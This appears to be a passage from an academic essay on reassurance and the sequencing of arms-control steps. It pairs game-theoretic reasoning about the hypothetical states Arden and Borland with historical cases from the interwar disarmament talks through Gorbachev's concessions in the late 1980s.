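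A decision that reassures one government may not reassure another. After a military coup in South Korea in 1961, American officials worried that its leader, Park Chung-hee, might be a communist agent. His crackdown on communists at home, though illiberal, helped to convince them that he was not. The Soviet government would have concluded from the same crackdown that it could not work with him.

*Getting Your Message Across*, a Boston College dissertation, gives a different reason why domestic politics matters. It argues that policymakers believe a rival's reassurance when its leaders risk their own political position by giving up some control over politics at home. On this account, a reform that Borland's leader could reverse next month would persuade few people in Arden. The two arguments are in some tension, because McManus and her coauthors value domestic decisions as safer than military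 ones. They are compatible if the leader accepts a risk from voters or party rivals that Arden cannot make worse.

Neither argument gives Arden a good reason to demand reforms as a precondition. If Borland releases prisoners because Arden insisted, Arden learns mainly that Borland wanted the talks. Borland may also see the demand as an attempt to weaken its government and feel less safe, even though the reforms were meant to be a safe signal.

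### From students to governments

Yoder and Haynes think policymakers should respond to stakes much as their students did. If experienced officials reason better than undergraduates, they should follow Kydd's logic more closely. But officials might then also fail less often, which weakens the discouraging part of the results. Yoder and Haynes answer that many of their subjects studied economics at a highly ranked programme and were probably better than most people at games of this kind. They also report that officials and students have behaved differently in some other experiments.

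The small sums of money are a more serious problem. A student who trusts the wrong partner loses 33 cents in the second round, while a government may lose a war. Greater stakes could make officials reason more carefully or make them more fearful, and an experiment with small sums cannot show which effect is stronger. The experiment is therefore better evidence about comparisons, such as whether medium stakes work better than low ones, than about how often real governments would succeed.

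Governments also decide in groups. In the studies Balliet and Van Lange combined, expectations correlated with cooperation at 0.60 when individuals played each other and at 0.43 when groups did. Even if Arden's president comes to believe Borland will cooperate, the cabinet may be less ready to act on that belief.

Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that models of reassurance have made it look easier than it is. One reason it is harder is that power shifts. Suppose Borland's economy is growing much faster than Arden's. A hostile Borland has good reason to behave well until it is stronger, so its good conduct today is weak evidence of how it will behave in twenty years. In Kydd's game, a first step worth 0.22 of today's treaty is worth only 0.11 of a betrayal that will be twice as valuable later. That is below the limit of 0.20 that applies when trust is at 10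 per cent, so even a hostile Borland would find the step worth taking.

A signal can also concern the wrong issue. If Borland scraps missiles, it may have given up its plans to take the strait, or it may have decided that ships would be a better way to take it. If Borland is hostile, it will encourage the first interpretation. Yoder points out that states may also bargain and reassure at the same time, which requires opposite messages. Borland wants to seem stubborn to get good terms on fishing rights, while its missile negotiators are trying to show that the two countries' aims are compatible. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, students play one game at a time, with a fixed type and payoffs that both sides know.

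They also know exactly how much trust is justified, because the experimenter tells them. Arden has to estimate both its own trust in Borland and Borland's trust in Arden. Suppose it puts both at 10 per cent and offers a first step worth 0.22, well inside the window. If the true figure is 8 per cent, the upper limit is 0.19, and a benign Borland will find the step too dangerous to match. If it is 12 per cent, the lower limit is 0.24, and a hostile Borland will match the step.

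## Disputes over order in disarmament talks, 1919 to 1962

Unlike participants in an experiment, governments have to judge each other's motives without being told the odds. Between 1919 and 1962 they argued in four sets of disarmament talks about what should come first, and each side usually suspected that the other had a hidden motive for the order it preferred. None of the talks produced the disarmament under discussion. Either the disagreement over order prevented governments that wanted a treaty from reaching one, or governments that did not want a treaty used the disagreement as an excuse.

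### France, Britain and the guarantee

The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men and presented this as a first step towards limits for all countries. France had the strongest army on the continent, but it had about 40 million people to Germany's 60 million and expected Germany to recover. In 1919 Britain and the United States had promised to help France against a German attack, and in return France had given up its plan to detach the Rhineland from Germany. The US Senate never approved the American promise, and the British one lapsed with it. French governments therefore wanted a new guarantee before they cut their forces.

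British governments thought that large armies themselves caused fear, and that a heavily armed France gave Germany a lasting grievance. They expected that if France disarmed, everyone would feel safer and need guarantees less. Many in London suspected that France wanted British soldiers to uphold its domination of Europe. The French suspected that Britain, protected by its navy, wanted its neighbours to disarm so that it would never have to defend them.

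The Draft Treaty of Mutual Assistance of 1923 was meant to satisfy both the states that wanted security guarantees first and those that wanted disarmament first. The council of the League of Nations would name the aggressor within four days of fighting breaking out, and other members on the same continent would have to help the victim with military force. But only a state that had reduced its arms as agreed could claim this help. France accepted the idea in principle. Britain's Labour government rejected it in July 1924, arguing that the guarantee was too uncertain to justify disarming and that Britain might need larger forces to honour it.

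That October the League's assembly approved the Geneva Protocol, which added compulsory arbitration. A state that went to war after refusing arbitration would count as the aggressor. The protocol would take effect only once a conference had adopted a plan for reducing arms, and it would lapse if governments did not carry out the plan. Britain's new Conservative government rejected the protocol in March 1925.

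Both texts had solved the problem of order on paper by making help and disarmament depend on each other. Britain refused because it did not want to promise the help, especially with the United States outside the League. Rathbun thinks this kind of open-ended commitment requires the most trust. Later that year, Britain did make a narrower promise in the Locarno treaties, agreeing to guarantee Germany's borders with France and Belgium.

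The disarmament conference opened in Geneva in February 1932. France proposed that governments put their bombers, largest warships and heaviest guns at the League's disposal, which would have provided security and disarmament at the same time. Germany demanded equal rights, meaning that the others should disarm to its level or let it rearm to theirs. Germany stayed away that autumn and returned in December, after the other main powers agreed that it should have equality within a system that gave security to all. The formula left open whether equality or security came first.

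Adolf Hitler took power in January 1933. By October, Britain, France and the United States supported a trial period of about four years, in which inspectors would check that Germany was keeping to its limits before France gave up its heavy weapons. Germany left the conference on 14 October, the day the British foreign secretary presented this plan, and announced that it was also leaving the League. The French government ended its search for a compromise in April 1934, and the conference faded out that summer. Wheeler (2006), in *International Security Negotiations*, notes that Germany had evaded the 1919 limits and left the League when it suited Hitler. No sequence of steps would have satisfied a German government that meant to rearm. In the 1920s, by contrast, a firmer British guarantee might well have changed what France was willing to do.

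### The Baruch Plan and Gromyko's reply

In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it had fewer than a dozen. On 14 June its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, presented a plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission that called for international controls to be in place before the United States gave up its bombs. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered with a draft convention that reversed the order, requiring countries to destroy their bombs before controls were set up.

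| Stage | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First | A treaty creates an international authority to own or manage all dangerous atomic work, with inspectors and agreed punishments | A convention bans the production and use of atomic weapons |
| Second | The authority starts work, and control becomes effective | States destroy all their atomic weapons within three months |
| Third | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of those it has | States pass laws within six months to punish violations |
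| Control | In place before the bombs go | A committee works out the details, with no inspectors in place before the bombs go |
| Veto | No state can veto punishment | The great powers keep their veto in the Security Council |

Under the sequence Baruch proposed, the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and halt its bomb programme while the United States was still armed. The Americans would also have had a large say in deciding when control had become effective. If they had backed out halfway, they would have kept their bombs and gained a survey of Soviet uranium. The Soviet government concluded that the plan would preserve the American atomic monopoly and let a body with a Western majority run part of the Soviet economy.

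Under the sequence Gromyko proposed, the United States would have destroyed its bombs with nobody checking whether other states were building any. American officials thought Moscow wanted to remove the one weapon that offset the much larger Soviet army, and they had little faith in Soviet promises. According to Wheeler, Franklin Roosevelt reportedly said in March 1945 that Stalin had broken every promise he made at Yalta. Gromyko's defenders could reply that the Americans would still have known how to make bombs, so they could have rebuilt their arsenal if another state cheated.

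In December 1946 the commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Two years later the Soviet Union offered to bring the ban and the control treaty into force together. Western governments still refused, because the Soviet version of control meant periodic inspection of declared plants. The commission stopped meeting in July 1949, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb a month later.

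In 1948 Moscow offered to give up the order it had insisted on, but the two sides stayed apart because they disagreed about how much control there would be as well as when it would start. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb. A ban without inspectors would have let him continue it in secret, while Baruch's inspectors would have stopped it. But a frightened Soviet government with no intention of attacking anyone would also have wanted a bomb while its main rival had one.

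### The Soviet proposals of May 1955

In September 1954, Moscow began to retreat from its demand for an immediate and unconditional ban. Clemens and Griffiths (1965) describe in *The Soviet Position on Arms Control and Disarmament* how far it had moved by the following spring, when the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada were negotiating in a UN subcommittee.

| Issue | Western position | Soviet position before 10 May 1955 | Soviet proposal of 10 May |
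|---|---|---|---|
| Size of forces | At most 1 to 1.5 million men for the United States, Soviet Union and China, and 650,000 for Britain and France | Each great power cuts its forces by a third | Accepts the Western figures |
| End of nuclear weapons | Late in the cuts to other forces | Halfway through those cuts | Accepts the Western timing |
| Control body | One body whose powers grow | A temporary body, then a permanent one | Accepts a single body |
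| Arrival of inspectors | Before each stage begins | As each stage begins | No change |
| Move to the next stage | After inspectors report | On a fixed timetable | No change |
| Access | Wherever inspectors need to go | Only to agreed places | No change |

The remaining gap was mostly about inspection and its timing. In its proposal, Moscow said it would not go further because states distrusted each other too much to open their factories, and because a treaty that provided for checks for hidden bombs would create "a false sense of security" when no inspector could be sure of finding them. It wanted the powers to start with a political declaration calling for the settlement of the main Cold War disputes. The same document proposed that inspectors then be posted at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields to watch for preparations for a surprise attack. Moscow implied that wider inspection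 might become acceptable as confidence grew, or might become unnecessary.

The French delegate said the Soviet proposal looked "too good to be true", and the American delegate was gratified to see so many Western ideas in it. But the Western governments adjourned the subcommittee on 18 May, over Soviet objections, to wait for a summit in Geneva. There the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, presented a revised version without the political declaration. Western leaders did not return to their own earlier proposals. Instead, on 21 July, President Eisenhower offered Open Skies, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would exchange military blueprints and photograph each other's territory from the air. On 6 September his disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, placed a "reservation" on every position the United States had taken before the summit.

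Washington now wanted inspection first, with disarmament to follow once there was a way to find hidden bombs. It suspected that Moscow was offering promises nobody could check in exchange for real cuts in Western forces. Soviet leaders thought the plan would gather information about targets without removing any weapons. By Eisenhower's account, Nikita Khrushchev told him at Geneva that it was an espionage plot. Bulganin objected more mildly in public, telling the Soviet parliament that both countries were large enough to hide whatever they liked from aircraft. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) dates the Soviet rejection to that speech, on 4 August, and counts the proposal as an immediate failure. Less than a year later, an American U-2 spy plane flew over the Soviet Union without permission.

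In January 1956 Bulganin proposed a treaty of friendship. Eisenhower replied that he wanted deeds, not words. Bulganin answered that Moscow had already cut its forces, given up a naval base in Finland and agreed to withdraw from Austria. In March he offered to set up the control body a month before the first reductions, moving closer to the Western position on when inspectors should arrive. In November he accepted aerial photography within 800 kilometres of the line between the two alliances in Europe. As Clemens and Griffiths point out, this was a limited concession because the zone covered much of NATO's defences and little Soviet territory. But the Soviet Union, which had objected to all aerial photography as spying, was now negotiating over where the aircraft could fly.

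### Did Washington want an agreement in 1955?

Evangelista (1990), in *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s*, used declassified American documents to find out why the talks failed when the two sides had come so close to agreement. He concluded that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time, which made the game "Deadlock" rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. A state in Deadlock would rather neither side cooperated than both, so the order of steps does not matter to it. Tit-for-tat and GRIT cannot help either, because they are ways of reaching mutual cooperation, which such a state does not want.

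The military's papers support him. In a June 1954 memorandum, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1954) repeated their view that it was "most unrealistic" to expect any agreement with Moscow that would not seriously harm American security. In January 1956, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956), Stassen argued that no agreement would be better than one that failed to open up the Soviet Union.

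But the chiefs gave "the entire pattern of past Soviet conduct" as a reason, along with the international situation. That sounds like distrust, which can produce the same refusal as a preference for an arms race. Suppose a government values a treaty that both sides keep at 5 points, no treaty at 3, and a treaty that the other side breaks at −10. It will sign only if it thinks the chance that the other side will comply is above 13/15, or about 87 per cent. If it thinks the chance is 50 per cent, it will oppose every treaty proposed and look as if it were in Deadlock, but better inspection or a change in Soviet conduct could still persuade it to sign. If it values a treaty that both sides keep at only 2 points, it will refuse even if it is certain that the other side would comply.

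Stassen's condition fits the first kind of government better, because he named something that would change his mind. The chiefs' position is harder to classify. Fearon suggests another possibility, that Eisenhower and his secretary of state were holding out for better terms. Evangelista's main conclusion still holds. When Moscow moved towards the Western order, Washington withdrew its own earlier terms instead of settling the remaining differences, so the order of the Soviet steps cannot have been the main obstacle in 1955.

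Evangelista also objects to treating a government as a single player. He thinks internal coalitions help decide how a state bargains, so "Washington did not want a treaty" is shorthand for the balance among officials who disagreed. A concession from Moscow could strengthen an official who wanted a deal without changing the generals' minds.

### Agreed principles and retained weapons

By 1960 the two sides were making similar complaints about each other's proposed order of steps. At the Ten Nation talks in Geneva, the communist delegations said the West wanted control first and disarmament later, while Western delegations said the Soviet plan allowed inspection only after disarmament. The communist delegations walked out in June. Khrushchev wrote to the British prime minister that the West cared only about controls that would supply NATO with espionage data.

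A year later John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, began private talks with the Soviet diplomat Valerian Zorin. According to the US State Department's *Telegram 5919 to certain diplomatic missions, June 19*, McCloy favoured simple reciprocal measures to build confidence. Zorin insisted on a commitment to general and complete disarmament, under which states would keep only the forces they needed for internal order. The department's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30* records Soviet suspicion that the Americans wanted to replace this goal with isolated measures that would bring inspectors to Soviet weapons. The Americans did not think principles were essential, and the department's *Editorial Note* on the talks shows that in July the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, was ready to move on to a specific American plan without them.

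In September Zorin accepted an American draft of the principles except for one sentence, which called for inspectors to verify both that a state had made the agreed cuts and that its remaining forces did not exceed the agreed levels. In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and Arthur Dean, another American negotiator, advised Washington to delete the sentence. They pointed out that the United States had been willing to negotiate without any principles, so refusing now might suggest it was "seeking a pretext to avoid agreement". McCloy could restate the American position in a separate letter. They also warned that the press should not take the principles as a sign that disarmament was close.

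Zorin and Stevenson (1961) sent eight principles to the UN on 20 September in the *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations*. States would disarm in stages, and a new stage would begin only after a review had confirmed the last one. No state should gain a military advantage along the way. Inspectors would have "unrestricted access without veto to all places as necessary", which suited the Americans, but the extent of control at each stage would depend on the disarmament measures under way, which suited Moscow. In letters exchanged the same day, McCloy said that inspectors had to check the weapons that states kept, and Zorin replied that this would be legalised espionage.

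Both objections were reasonable. Suppose Borland declares 100 missiles and scraps 30 in front of Arden's inspectors. The inspectors know that 30 are gone but can't tell whether 70 or 120 remain, so Arden might cut its own forces to match a false number. But if the inspectors visit the remaining missiles, Arden learns where to aim, which is the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe.

Soviet leaders had a particular reason to worry about inspection. They had boasted for years about their long-range missiles, but on 21 September, the day after the two governments published the principles, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for them. Inspectors counting retained weapons would have confirmed this weakness, whether or not Soviet leaders intended to cheat.

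Eighteen nations were due to resume the talks in Geneva in March 1962, though France refused to attend. The Soviet draft treaty repeated the agreed rule about moving between stages but still gave inspectors no right to check weapons that were not yet due for destruction. The Americans proposed a compromise called zonal inspection, in which each country would divide its territory into zones and open more of them to inspectors as disarmament advanced. If Borland had 100 declared sites spread evenly over ten zones and had hidden extra missiles in two of the zones, inspectors who chose three zones at random would have a 53 per cent chance of picking at least one of those two. They would learn the location of only about 30 declared sites. Moscow rejected the idea as inspection before disarmament, and therefore as espionage.

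Moscow made a concession of its own in September 1962, when Gromyko said that each superpower could keep a limited number of missiles on its own territory until the end of the second stage. When Western diplomats asked for details, his colleague Semyon Tsarapkin answered that they must first accept the idea in principle. A year after agreeing on principles, the two sides were again disputing whether principles or details came first. The committee continued to meet but never produced a treaty on general and complete disarmament.

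### The joker

John Spanier and Joseph Nogee offered a general explanation for failures of this kind in *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962). They argued that each side filled its proposals with attractive promises and added at least one "joker", a clause the other was sure to refuse. The side that refused would then look like the enemy of disarmament. If they were right, an argument about order could serve the same purpose, because a government could demand a first step that its rival would never take.

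Several proposals fit the description. In June 1960 the Soviet Union proposed eliminating foreign bases and all means of delivering nuclear weapons in the first stage, which Clemens and Griffiths say would have ended the main American and British deterrent. The communist delegations then left the talks just before the Americans were due to present a new plan, though the Soviet delegate, Zorin, knew it was coming. Eisenhower later recalled that he had been sure Moscow would refuse his Open Skies proposal. In September 1961 the State Department told its negotiators that resuming the talks would help maintain a "posture of reasonableness".

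A clause that one side cannot accept may be a "joker", added to make that side reject the plan, or it may be something the other side needs. Stalin would not accept Baruch's inspectors, but no American government could have given up its bombs without them. One way to tell the difference is to see whether the side that wrote the clause will give it up. At the 1955 summit Bulganin dropped his demand for the removal of foreign bases, which suggests that it was not a joker. However, he also added a limit of 150,000 to 200,000 men on the armies of smaller states when NATO was planning a West German army of 500,000, which suggests that this clause was one. In 1961 the Americans deleted the sentence that was blocking agreement on the principles, though neither side changed its policy.

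Clemens and Griffiths found that the journal of the Cominform, the Soviet-led organisation of communist parties, hardly mentioned the American withdrawal, and did so only from late November. If Moscow had made its 1955 offer only to embarrass the West, it would be expected to have publicised the withdrawal widely. Clemens and Griffiths suggest that Moscow kept quiet to avoid alienating Western moderates. That would still mean it valued better relations more than an easy propaganda victory. This evidence does not prove that Moscow would have accepted serious inspection. Bloomfield, Clemens and Griffiths (1965), in *Soviet Interests in Arms Control and Disarmament*, warn that a conciliatory position on disarmament could have been purely a tactic for reducing tension.

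The claim that the order of steps itself blocked agreement best fits the dispute over retained weapons. Each side had a sound military reason for its position, and neither could give way without serious risk. But the claim explains only why the two governments could not agree on inspection. Neither shows much sign of having been ready to abolish its armed forces in any order. The claim also fits France in the 1920s fairly well, though Britain's refusal to give the guarantee did more damage than any dispute about timing. Lack of will explains Germany's conduct after January 1933 and most American conduct in 1955. The talks of 1946 fit both explanations, since the risks of going first were real and Stalin was already building a bomb.

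Diplomats at the time had much less information than Evangelista, who relied partly on a memorandum about disarmament that the American defence secretary, Charles Wilson, sent to Eisenhower in June 1955. Officials refused to declassify much of it in 1982 and released it in full only in July 1989.

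## What came first in the arms agreements of 1963 to 1991

Between 1963 and 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union reached the kinds of agreement they had failed to reach in the 1950s. If the steps-first view is right, concrete steps should have led to better relations, whereas on the agreement-first view political change should have come earlier and made the steps possible. Dates alone cannot show which view is right, because a government may take a step when it already expects relations to improve.

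### The summer of 1963

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, President Kennedy asked Americans to re-examine their attitude towards the Soviet Union. He said the United States would hold no more nuclear tests in the atmosphere as long as other states held none, and announced that talks on a test ban would soon open in Moscow. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Within days Khrushchev welcomed it and said his country would stop building strategic bombers. On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up a hotline, and on 5 August they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Over the following months, according to Russia Matters, each side also announced cuts in military spending and in the production of material for nuclear weapons, and pulled some troops back from the front lines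 in Central Europe. They did not negotiate these moves in detail.

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni treated these months as a real-world trial of step-by-step conciliation in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967). He recognised that most of the gestures mattered more psychologically than militarily. The United States, for example, had just finished a large series of tests, so a pause did it little military harm. In his view, small moves were enough to start the thaw because each side answered the other's in rough proportion. In his account, the steps succeeded faster than American politics would allow, and the exchange slowed in the autumn because of West German objections, the coming American election and a worry in Washington that public hopes were rising too fast.

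The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) likewise credits Kennedy's halt in testing with leading quickly to the treaty. The rival explanation starts with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which brought both countries close to nuclear war. An article in The New York Review of Books (1970) described relations between Washington and Moscow as manic-depressive and the treaty as the "up" phase after Cuba. The two governments were also negotiating a test ban well before Kennedy's speech. A Hoover Institution essay says the talks that produced the treaty began in 1961, and Khrushchev had already agreed to receive Western negotiators in Moscow when Kennedy spoke.

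In August 1962 the United States and Britain offered Moscow a ban on all nuclear tests except underground ones, and Moscow refused. Khrushchev accepted much the same terms in July 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, a worsening Soviet quarrel with China and Kennedy's speech at American University. He later praised the speech to the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, so it probably made agreement easier. But he had agreed to the talks before Kennedy gave it, and the crisis and the quarrel with China better explain that decision.

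The treaty also avoided the dispute over inspection. Negotiators had failed to agree to ban all tests, partly because Washington wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet soil and Moscow would accept no more than three. Each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside the other's territory, so banning them required no inspectors. Both countries went on testing underground, and the United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

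### Biological weapons, 1969 to 1972

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced biological weapons without asking Moscow to do the same. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study of unilateral initiatives published by the UN's disarmament research institute, finds no sign that he had discussed the decision with the Soviet government beforehand. His scientific advisers had told him that the weapons acted slowly, stored badly and had little use on a battlefield, so he gave up little. The United States began destroying its stocks in 1971, and in 1972 the two countries signed a convention banning such weapons.

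Taking a step first succeeded in the sense that the governments signed a convention. But the convention had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it. Bidgood and Revill cite later interviews with senior Russian scientists which suggest that the Soviet military would not have believed American assurances at the time. A real and fairly public act of disarmament therefore failed to reassure the Soviet military, the group it most needed to convince, and the Soviet government's signature was poor evidence that the military had been reassured.

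### The Basic Principles and SALT I

At their Moscow summit in May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed limits on weapons before they signed a statement of political principles. They signed the ABM Treaty and the SALT I agreement on 26 May, after two and a half years of negotiation, and the Basic Principles of Relations on 29 May. SALT I therefore did not depend on settled principles. It did not depend on calm relations either. Nixon had ordered the mining of North Vietnam's harbours less than three weeks earlier, and Brezhnev, who was arming North Vietnam, still went ahead with the summit.

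The principles committed both governments to "peaceful coexistence" and restraint, and described efforts to gain "unilateral advantage at the expense of the other" as inconsistent with these aims. Soviet leaders valued the document mainly because it recognised their country as an equal. In Soviet doctrine, peaceful coexistence ruled out war between the superpowers but allowed the ideological struggle to continue, including support for revolutionary movements abroad. Many Americans came to read the document as a Soviet promise not to exploit conflicts in the Third World. The political scientist Alexander George later regarded it as partly a pseudo-agreement, because its wording hid the two sides' disagreement over what restraint required.

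They soon accused each other of breaking it. Americans objected to Soviet support for Cuban troops in Angola in 1975 and to Soviet intervention in Ethiopia two years later. Soviet officials could reply that Washington had gained its own advantage by shutting them out of peace talks between Egypt and Israel. SALT II, signed in June 1979, was still awaiting Senate approval when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December, and President Carter asked the Senate to put it aside. Crescenzi, Best and Kwon (2010), in *Reciprocity in International Studies*, quote Axelrod and the political scientist Robert Keohane as saying that détente, the relaxation of tensions in the 1970s, collapsed partly because each side thought the other was taking advantage of its restraint.

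The Basic Principles may have made this worse by turning competition in Africa into a broken promise, but Americans were unlikely to accept the invasion of Afghanistan calmly even without them. The document also had some value at the time, since it gave Brezhnev something to show colleagues who doubted that Washington would ever treat them as equals. On balance it probably did modest harm, because it raised expectations that the two governments had no agreed way of meeting.

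The weapons limits lasted longer. Both governments said they would keep to SALT I after it expired in 1977, and they broadly observed SALT II, which never came into force, until the United States exceeded one of its ceilings in 1986. The limits survived a breakdown in relations that the principles were supposed to prevent, although a sceptic such as Gray could argue that they survived because they required so little of either side.

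*Getting Your Message Across* examines nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States and judges whether the American assessment of each was correct. American officials judged Soviet intentions correctly over SALT I and incorrectly over the Basic Principles, although both agreements came out of the same summit. They may have done better on SALT I partly because they had watched the Soviet side bargain over missiles for years and had many small clues to judge by. In March 1972, for example, Nixon and his chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, discussed whether the Soviet delegates were drinking less, which Smith took as a sign that they were working more seriously.

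### Vienna and Helsinki

In October 1973 NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, opened talks in Vienna on reducing their troops in Central Europe. The talks lasted more than fifteen years and led to no reductions. In 1976 the Warsaw Pact said it had 805,000 ground troops in the area. Western governments thought the true figure was at least 150,000 higher, and they wanted to agree on the figures before either side cut its troops.

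The West had good reason not to accept the Warsaw Pact's count of its own troops. Both sides came to accept, in principle, a ceiling of 700,000 ground troops for each alliance. To reach it, the Pact would have had to remove 105,000 troops by its own count, but at least 255,000 by the Western count. If the West had accepted the Eastern figures, the Pact could have made all its promised cuts and still kept at least 150,000 more troops than the treaty allowed.

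In December 1985 the West gave up its demand that the two sides agree on troop figures before making cuts. It proposed that the United States withdraw 5,000 troops and the Soviet Union 11,500, that neither alliance add troops for three years, and that each side accept up to 30 inspections a year. The Warsaw Pact objected to the inspections, and the talks remained deadlocked. The dispute over what to settle first was therefore an obstacle in Vienna, but not the only one. Neither side had been in much of a hurry. Moscow wanted to keep its armies in Eastern Europe, and American officials had welcomed the talks partly as an argument against senators who wanted to bring American troops home without waiting for Soviet cuts.

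The talks closed in February 1989, shortly after the Warsaw Pact published detailed figures on its own forces. New negotiations opened in March, and about twenty months later, in November 1990, the two alliances signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which included an exchange of data and extensive inspections. These negotiations succeeded more because the Soviet government was ready to reveal its forces and withdraw them than because the negotiators had found a better sequence than their predecessors.

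A second set of talks began with less ambitious measures. In the Helsinki Final Act of August 1975, 35 states endorsed principles, including respect for existing borders, and promised to announce large military exercises, so the political agreement and the concrete step came in the same document. The same states agreed on much stricter measures at Stockholm in September 1986.

| Rule | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 |
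|---|---|---|
| Exercises a state announces | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks |
| Notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Soviet territory covered | A strip 250 km wide along the European borders | Everything west of the Urals |
| Foreign observers | If the host chooses to invite them | Host must invite them at 17,000 troops |
| Inspection | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right to refuse |

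Supporters of small steps can point out that the Helsinki measures gave governments something to build on and officials a decade of practice, while the Vienna negotiators, who tried to settle the hard question of numbers first, had nothing to build on. But practice does not explain when Moscow accepted inspections on its soil. In 1981, during the Solidarity crisis in Poland, it announced a very large exercise without saying how many troops would take part. It accepted inspections only in August 1986, when Gorbachev had been in power for over a year. He was willing to let foreigners check, and Helsinki had already established the forum and the habit of giving notice.

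### Gorbachev's halt in testing

Mikhail Gorbachev's first large gesture was similar to Kennedy's, but the United States did not reciprocate. In July 1985 he announced that the Soviet Union would stop all nuclear tests from 6 August until the end of the year, and for longer if the United States also stopped. He extended the halt several times, during which the United States held more than 20 tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing after an American test in February 1987.

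Bidgood and Revill give several reasons for the refusal. American officials remembered that Khrushchev had stopped testing in 1958 and abruptly resumed three years later. The United States was modernising its nuclear forces while the Soviet programme had slowed, so a halt would have affected the two countries unequally. Reagan told reporters in August 1985 that the Soviets had finished their tests and that the United States would not be able to catch up. Some of his officials also suspected that Gorbachev wanted to obstruct the Strategic Defense Initiative, Reagan's missile defence programme. A Soviet document prepared for the 1986 Reykjavik summit suggests they were at least partly right, since it describes how limits on testing could restrict American work on space weapons.

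It did not help that Gorbachev made his offer public only a day after writing to Reagan on 28 July. Jack Matlock, a Soviet specialist on Reagan's staff, called this typical Soviet procedure when Moscow expected no agreement. Meanwhile, the White House quickly invited Soviet experts to observe a test in Nevada, so that it could present the invitation as a counter to the Soviet "ploy". The Soviet news agency dismissed the invitation as a distraction.

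Yet the two countries made progress on testing after the halt began. Soviet and American experts met six times between July 1986 and July 1987 to discuss it. The two countries visited each other's test sites in January 1988 and measured each other's explosions later that year, and in 1990 they ratified two treaties from the 1970s that limited the size of tests. Bidgood and Revill think the moratorium helped revive the subject, and they quote the political scientist Alan Collins, who argued that Moscow's persistence despite American resistance began to reduce Western distrust. Osgood hoped for this kind of delayed response, but it is hard to attribute to the halt because so much else changed between 1985 and 1990.

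### Which acts changed American minds

Kydd applied his theory of costly signals to these years. Walsh (2007), in *Do States Play Signaling Games?*, summarises what he found in the statements of American politicians, analysts and newspaper editorials. Offers that cost Moscow little, such as the proposals of 1985 to stop nuclear tests and missile deployments, had little effect on what Americans believed. Four later acts had much more:

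- accepting the "zero option" on intermediate-range missiles, which Reagan had proposed in 1981 and which became the INF Treaty of December 1987
- withdrawing from Afghanistan, which Soviet troops completed in February 1989
- cutting conventional forces unilaterally, as Gorbachev promised at the United Nations in December 1988
- letting the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989.

The 1988 promise covered 500,000 troops and included withdrawing 50,000 troops and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe, the forces that NATO feared most in a surprise attack. A Soviet government planning such an attack would have given up a good deal by keeping that promise, but it could have paused its nuclear tests for a few months at little risk.

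Deborah Larson, a political scientist who studies the psychology of mistrust, places more weight on repetition. In *Anatomy of Mistrust* (1997), she argues that officials who already see a rival as hostile can explain away almost any single concession as weakness or a trick, so Gorbachev needed to make a series of them without waiting for anything in return. If Kydd is right, Gorbachev could have saved time by starting with a large step, but Larson's argument implies that such a step might have met the same suspicion as the test halt, and that the later acts succeeded partly because of the earlier ones. The order of events fits both accounts, since Gorbachev's concessions grew larger as they became more numerous.

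Richard Bitzinger doubted that unilateral steps deserved any credit. In the subtitle of his RAND paper *Gorbachev and GRIT*, he asked whether arms control succeeded because of unilateral actions "or in spite of them". The INF Treaty partly supports his doubt, because Gorbachev made his decisive concessions in negotiations. In February 1987 he stopped insisting that the treaty depend on limits to Reagan's missile defences, and Washington gave up its own missiles in exchange. Osgood's plan was supposed to make such a trade unnecessary at the beginning.

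Others trace the cause to earlier events. Kieninger recounts that Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, believed NATO had to deploy its own missiles in 1983 before Moscow would agree to remove any. The deployment gave Moscow something to gain from the zero option, but it cannot explain the withdrawal from Afghanistan. Nogee, in *Gorbachev's Arms Control Strategy*, stresses that Gorbachev saw an arms agreement as essential to his reforms at home and would make real concessions to get one. If so, the steps resulted from a political change that had already happened in Moscow, though Americans could still have learned of that change through them.

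In *Power, interests and trust*, Forsberg (1999) offers growing trust as one explanation for the end of the Cold War. *Security dilemmas and the end of the Cold War* (1999) accepts that Gorbachev's graduated steps helped to end the military confrontation but objects that the Cold War was about more than the military balance. Two of the four acts Kydd lists were not arms control, which supports the objection. Americans probably learned more about Soviet aims from events in Warsaw and Berlin than they could have learned from the scrapping of missiles, however many were scrapped.

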